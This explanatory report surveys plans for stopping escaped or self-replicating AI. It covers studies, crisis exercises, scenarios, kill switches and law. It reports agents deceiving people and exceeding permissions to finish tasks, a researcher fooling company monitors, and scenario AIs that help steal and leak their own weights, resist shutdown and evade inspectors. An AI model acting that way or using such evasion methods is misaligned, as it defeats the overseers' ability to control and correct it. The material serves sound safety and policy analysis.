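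METR found that the agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do, all of which a hidden deployment would need. When given hard tasks, they often deceived people or went beyond their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

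The companies' monitoring was imperfect. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had an important advantage in that nobody was monitoring their notes and brainstorming. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had covered the notes too. Current models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks, and the companies can read it, so it would be very hard for an AI to do the same.

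METR depended on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have left the study without the public finding out, and all of them could remove private information from the report. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant to the main conclusion. It stands by its findings, but they describe the models of early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months, and tentatively planned a similar study for late 2026.

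## Scenarios, crisis exercises and plans for shutting down a spread-out AI

Nobody has yet had to fight an AI that has spread across computers around the world, so planners study the problem by writing scenarios and having officials act out a crisis. Both methods are good at exposing gaps in a plan, such as a missing list of vital systems or two sensible responses that can't both be carried out. They are poor guides to how likely the crisis is, because extra detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only an 11% chance.

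Comparing scenarios can also show which assumptions matter, if the scenarios start from the same place and differ in only a few ways. Three scenarios about a fictional American company called OpenBrain can be compared this way because they use the same AI models and much of the same timeline, but differ on where an AI's copies could run.

### An AI with no reason to leave

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month as it builds superhuman AI. The group considered 2027 roughly the most likely year for this to happen, though their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo and his coauthor Eli Lifland acknowledge that much of the scenario is guesswork.

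In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. But the company improves its algorithms only four times faster than before, because programming was only one of the limits on its progress. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think about 50 times as fast as people, and its progress is 50 times faster than normal. The number of copies has risen by only half, so most of the gain comes from better copies.

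Stealing model weights gives China only limited help in this scenario. In February, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a file of about 3 TB, by taking roughly 25 pieces from separate servers. They send each piece slowly enough to avoid a spike in traffic, and the active part of the theft takes less than two hours. Six months later, China's leading AI project still advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because China has only 10% of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20%.

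Agent-4 turns out to have its own goals. As in Shulman's superorganism, individual copies do not mind ending, but the group tries to preserve itself and gain influence. It does not try to escape from OpenBrain, where it already has hundreds of thousands of instances and the company trusts it to design the next model. If it left, it would have to find its own hardware.

### An escaped AI that needs hosts

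In one ending of *AI 2027*, people decide to shut down Agent-4 and it does not resist. Kokotajlo has since called this a flaw. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted. It also gives OpenBrain two close American competitors.

In one scenario, an AI called Agent-4 at first avoids smuggling out its own weights, because it would have few processors, no excuse if caught, and no powerful allies. Instead, it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal it, and for a few weeks it runs in China's best data centres. When China also decides to stop running it, Agent-4 sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud companies, then leaks them on Hugging Face, GitHub, BitTorrent and dozens of underground forums.

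After the leak, nobody can delete every copy of Agent-4, but it still has very little hardware. So it writes to political leaders in several dozen countries and offers to protect them from American dominance if they run it in their data centres. More than a dozen countries start using it.

The United States responds by threatening sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4 and offering 15% of its own AI computing power, to be shared among countries that let inspectors search their large data centres for the model. According to a note to the scenario, this might fail because Agent-4 might be able to disguise itself from the inspectors.

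The crisis ends with a treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months, while intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing below 5% of the total. Such a shutdown could weaken the defenders' relative position. If hidden computing is 5% of the total, everyone else has 19 times as much before the shutdown but at most about twice as much afterwards, unless inspectors find the hidden machines.

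The treaty holds only because the AIs support it. They put their chance of taking over at 10%, so they settle for a secret deal that promises them three-quarters of outer space. Kokotajlo found this course of events a bit too fast and optimistic, but said that similar things often happen in the exercises his group runs.

### Many weaker AIs on rented servers

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* begins with a large number of weaker AIs. In mid-2026, somebody releases the weights of a model that can replicate itself. Some people run it carelessly, while others deliberately send out copies with money and instructions to multiply. The scenario has about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026, a million by April 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. About 70% of the early ones are trying to earn money, mostly for the people who launched them. Another 20% are waging cyberwar for governments, and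 3% have destructive goals.

The first of those dates has passed, and nobody has reported a self-supporting population of 100,000. Small open-weight models did copy themselves from machine to machine in Palisade Research's easy tests. Either it is harder for such copies to support themselves than the scenario assumes, or fewer people have tried to launch them.

Rent alone might not stop them. With the prices and 64 sessions per server used earlier for Kimi K3, 1.7 million instances would need about 27,000 eight-processor servers. These would cost $390 million to $620 million a month, or $230 to $365 per instance. An agent that could do skilled work online might earn much more than that, at least until competition between copies pushed its pay down. Finding enough servers would be harder than paying for them. In a comment on the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, its author put the limit at a few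 million instances because Agent-2 is so large.

An AI that keeps growing on rented servers is unlikely to stay secret, and the companies that own the servers can switch them off. Suppose each rented server has a 1% chance per month of exposing the AI. If the AI rents ten servers, the chance of discovery within a month is about 10%. If it rents 500, the chance is over 99%.

The scenario suggests that people may know about a population of rogue AIs and still be unable to remove it. In the example, hosting companies would find only about five of the 500 servers in the first month, and would find the rest quickly only if those five led to them, perhaps through a shared payment account. In the scenario, governments know about the rogue AIs but could eliminate them all only by closing most data centres, so they concentrate on the most harmful ones. Agent-2 spreads further after somebody at a hosting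 company discovers it on the servers and sells its weights instead of reporting it. When governments make hosts check their customers' identities, some AIs steal identities or pay people to rent servers for them.

Detection is not enough, as this reply shows, but cutting off compute might still work. A government could order hosts to suspend every large customer whose identity they couldn't confirm. Some innocent customers would lose service, but nobody would need to find each copy. The order would work best against a model like Agent-2, which needs servers that few companies own, and would do little against a small model that runs on ordinary computers.

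### Who did it?

Even a government with good tools has to know whom to use them against. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, report on an exercise that tested this. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

Each run took two hours. Players acted as the most senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had held top posts. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

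In the first round, players learn of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, set a week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

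The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

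Copying makes it harder to determine who is behind an attack by AI agents. Investigators who captured one of the agents might identify its model within hours, but that would not reveal who was running it. A government could use stolen weights, a criminal could use an open-weight model, and a rogue AI could use either. A government might also disguise its own attack as the work of a rogue AI.

Players therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was to blame. They wanted to strengthen the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They kept finding that the government lacked the means to take these steps. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether anyone could shut down only those, or how the shutdown would affect the public. Some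 wanted physical off-switches inside the machines, since an attacker might control the software. In one run, players realised that the AI had probably compromised the phone and computer networks they would use to coordinate their response.

They also wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, and a way to capture and study copies of the AI. Players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

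Many players thought that an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but this is weak evidence about a real crisis because the designers had already decided that the agents would spread everywhere before anyone identified them. The designers had also settled the question of blame by the second round, whereas a real government might still be arguing about it. The finding about China is more useful because it doesn't depend on how capable the agents are.

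### A nuclear pulse from space

In the second round, players suggested counterattacks ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three extreme options, which he chose because they might work worldwide and the United States might be able to use them alone and at short notice. He assumes an AI that threatens people on a huge scale, has spread or soon will, and can survive without human help.

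The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy the processors running the AI, or at least their power supply. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, the fastest part of which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its full strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, this part would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre conductor, enough to ruin many small components.

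The strongest part of the pulse covers a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than 75% of full strength over about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The atmosphere would also need an unknown amount of time to recover between explosions.

Many of the targets might survive an electromagnetic pulse. A windowless, metal-clad building cuts the pulse's strength about tenfold, and the buildings that house large computing facilities may provide good protection. Nobody can find out how well the method works without trying it. Stored copies are even more likely to survive. Long cables collect much more of the pulse's energy than short ones, so an unplugged drive inside a building would probably survive. The AI could return once a person or a robot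 it controlled connected that drive to a working server.

The harm to people would be enormous. The pulse could wreck electricity grids and the communications that people would need to fight what remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable, and that defenders who know which data centres the AI is using would do better to cut the power to them.

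### Turning off the internet

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop an AI from sending out more copies of itself and from coordinating the ones it has. Vermeer considers three ways to do it, all of which are difficult because engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail.

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the biggest network companies all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change. A capable AI might also set up new routes through machines it controlled.

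The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, looks easier to attack. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, many computers keep their own records of recent addresses, so most lookups would fail only about a day after the servers were shut down. An AI could also save the numerical addresses and carry on without the names, which Vermeer points out exist for people's convenience.

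The most thorough method is to disconnect cables. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and disconnecting key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, and satellites and private links would remain.

Even a partial shutdown could slow the spread of large models. Over a link of one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take three months to send. But a 50-kilobyte message would take less than half a second, so copies that had already spread could still coordinate. They could also keep working on the machines they occupied, and a shutdown would not delete their weights. Vermeer therefore describes a shutdown as a way to contain an AI, with other methods needed to remove it.

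Shutting down networks would disrupt payments, emergency services, industry and the armed forces, and make it harder for defenders to send out software fixes. The US president might have authority to close American networks under the Communications Act of 1934, which allows this during a war or threat of war, but it is unclear whether a rogue AI would count as either. The act gives no power over networks abroad.

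### Sending software after the AI

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, though nobody has built them. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would break into machines that the rogue AI had taken over and delete it.

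Vermin can contain an AI, but only hunters can eliminate it. In the earlier example of 1,000 usable machines, where copies double every hour and defenders remove half of them each day, the number of copies settles at 958. If vermin permanently held half of the machines, it would settle at 479. If hunters instead cut the time needed to remove half the copies from a day to two hours, it would settle at 500, and if they cut it to less than an hour, the AI would eventually die out.

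Hunters could also delete stored copies, but only on machines they could reach over a network, not on drives kept offline.

Both tools, the vermin and the hunter, might get out of control. Vermin would take processing power from hospitals and businesses as well as from the rogue AI. Designers could build in an off-switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. A hunter has to be skilled and independent enough to beat the rogue AI, yet remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict. The hunter's big advantage is hardware, because defenders could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal or rent what it needed.

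Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because the methods interfere with each other. The AI tools need a network to reach infected machines, and a pulse would destroy the defenders' own data centres along with the AI's.

He concludes that existing tools may not be effective and that prevention is therefore essential. But he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. His conclusion is strongest for an AI that has already spread worldwide and no longer needs people. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, reject the idea that a superintelligent AI would be nearly omnipotent, since it would still face limits of computation and physics.

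### Keeping the weights from leaving

Preventing an AI from escaping is much easier than reversing an escape. *AI 2027* rates security on RAND's scale. Level 2 stops only low-priority attacks by capable hackers, level 3 is meant to stop insiders and leading criminal groups, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to defend against governments. In the scenario, OpenBrain is at about level 3 when China steals Agent-2.

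A limit on outgoing data would have made that theft much harder. The fictional data centre can send out around 100 GB per second, so a 3 TB file can leave without attracting much attention. Serving customers takes far less bandwidth if they mostly receive text. A million sessions that each produce ten tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, need only 40 MB per second. With outgoing data capped at that rate, the file would take about 21 hours to leave, even if the thief used the entire connection and the company served no customers. Images and video need more bandwidth, but the company could send them from machines that don't hold its best model.

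A limit on outgoing data works equally well against a spy and an AI trying to send out its own weights, as long as neither can change the limit. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain puts its AI system Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, which could let Agent-4 change such a limit.

### The state of kill switches

AI companies are also building ways to stop agents quickly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) reports that companies are combining monitoring with ways to cut off an agent's resources, because a powerful AI runs across many computers and no single button can switch it off.

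OpenAI changed its procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems. An AI monitor now reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff if one seems to be doing something dangerous. The company believes this monitor would have alerted it more than a day before the break-in. After an alert, staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Thirty minutes may be too long if the agent already has access to a suitable outside machine, since half an hour was sometimes enough to set up a copy in Palisade Research's tests.

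Any such system depends on noticing the problem. Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks it had designed. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. The other 12 sometimes got through, so an agent that could try repeatedly would have a good chance of success.

MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to stop one request, one agent or everything on a company's account, and it then blocks the passwords and other credentials the agents need. The block affects only services that check with the product, so an agent with its own weights and server could keep running, though it would lose access to the company's systems.

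A more ambitious proposal is to build the shutdown mechanism into the hardware. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. If an AI escaped, the licensing authority could refuse to renew the licences of the chips it was using. Versions of this technology exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to defeat. The countries that make or buy the chips would also have to cooperate, and millions of existing chips would stay outside the system until they wore out. The authority would also gain great power, since it could use the same method to shut down a rival's AI.

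### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly considered copies that a company still controls. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which it defined as stopping a model's training and shutting down every copy or modified version under the developer's control. This would not have covered stolen copies or copies that other people had downloaded.

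SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, has no shutdown requirement. It makes large developers report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those deadlines suit an investigation better than an emergency in which copies could double every hour. The European Union's AI Act will require certain high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but this would halt only one system in one place.

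Governments could also regulate the companies that rent out processors. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. An escaped AI could evade this rule by posing as an American, so checks meant to stop escaped AIs would have to cover everyone who rents large amounts of computing power. A simple identity check stopped every model in the RepliBench tests, but later models may get past such checks.

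The US government can already force a developer to withdraw a model, which is effective when the model has stayed with that developer. It did this in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Which measures survive a leak

Once weights are on computers that nobody can identify, protecting the original file no longer helps, and defenders have to concentrate on the machines that could run the copies:

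| Measure | What it acts on | Use against a model that has already leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger security and limits on outgoing data | Weights | None, though it protects later models |
| Closing download pages | Weights | Slows new users but leaves existing copies |
| Monitoring agents and cancelling their credentials | Instances and their access | Denies them services that check the credentials |
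| Identity checks on cloud customers | Compute | Works with hosts that obey the rules |
| Switching off data centres | Compute | Works wherever the operator or government cooperates |
| Chips that need a licence | Compute | Works only on chips with the mechanism built in |
| Internet shutdown | Connections | Slows further copying while existing copies keep running |
| Nuclear pulse | Compute and electricity | Uncertain, and would probably miss unplugged copies |
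| Digital vermin | Compute | Reduces the number of machines available to the AI |
| Hunter/killer AI | Instances and stored copies | Works only on machines it can reach |

The measures that act on compute need cooperation from almost everyone who has a lot of it. If governments and companies kept the AI off 95% of the world's AI computing power, the other 5% could still run 1.7 to 8.6 million simultaneous sessions, based on Li and Bye's estimate of 33 to 171 million worldwide. The AI would be unlikely to get all of the remaining 5%, but a single government willing to host it could give it a large share.

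Restricting compute after a leak also becomes less effective over time. If the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling about 13-fold a year, a group that can afford to run 100 instances of a leaked model today could afford about 1,300 instances of an equally capable model a year later. The restrictions would therefore mainly give defenders time to repair vulnerable systems and build better AI of their own before models as capable as the leaked one became cheap enough to run almost anywhere.
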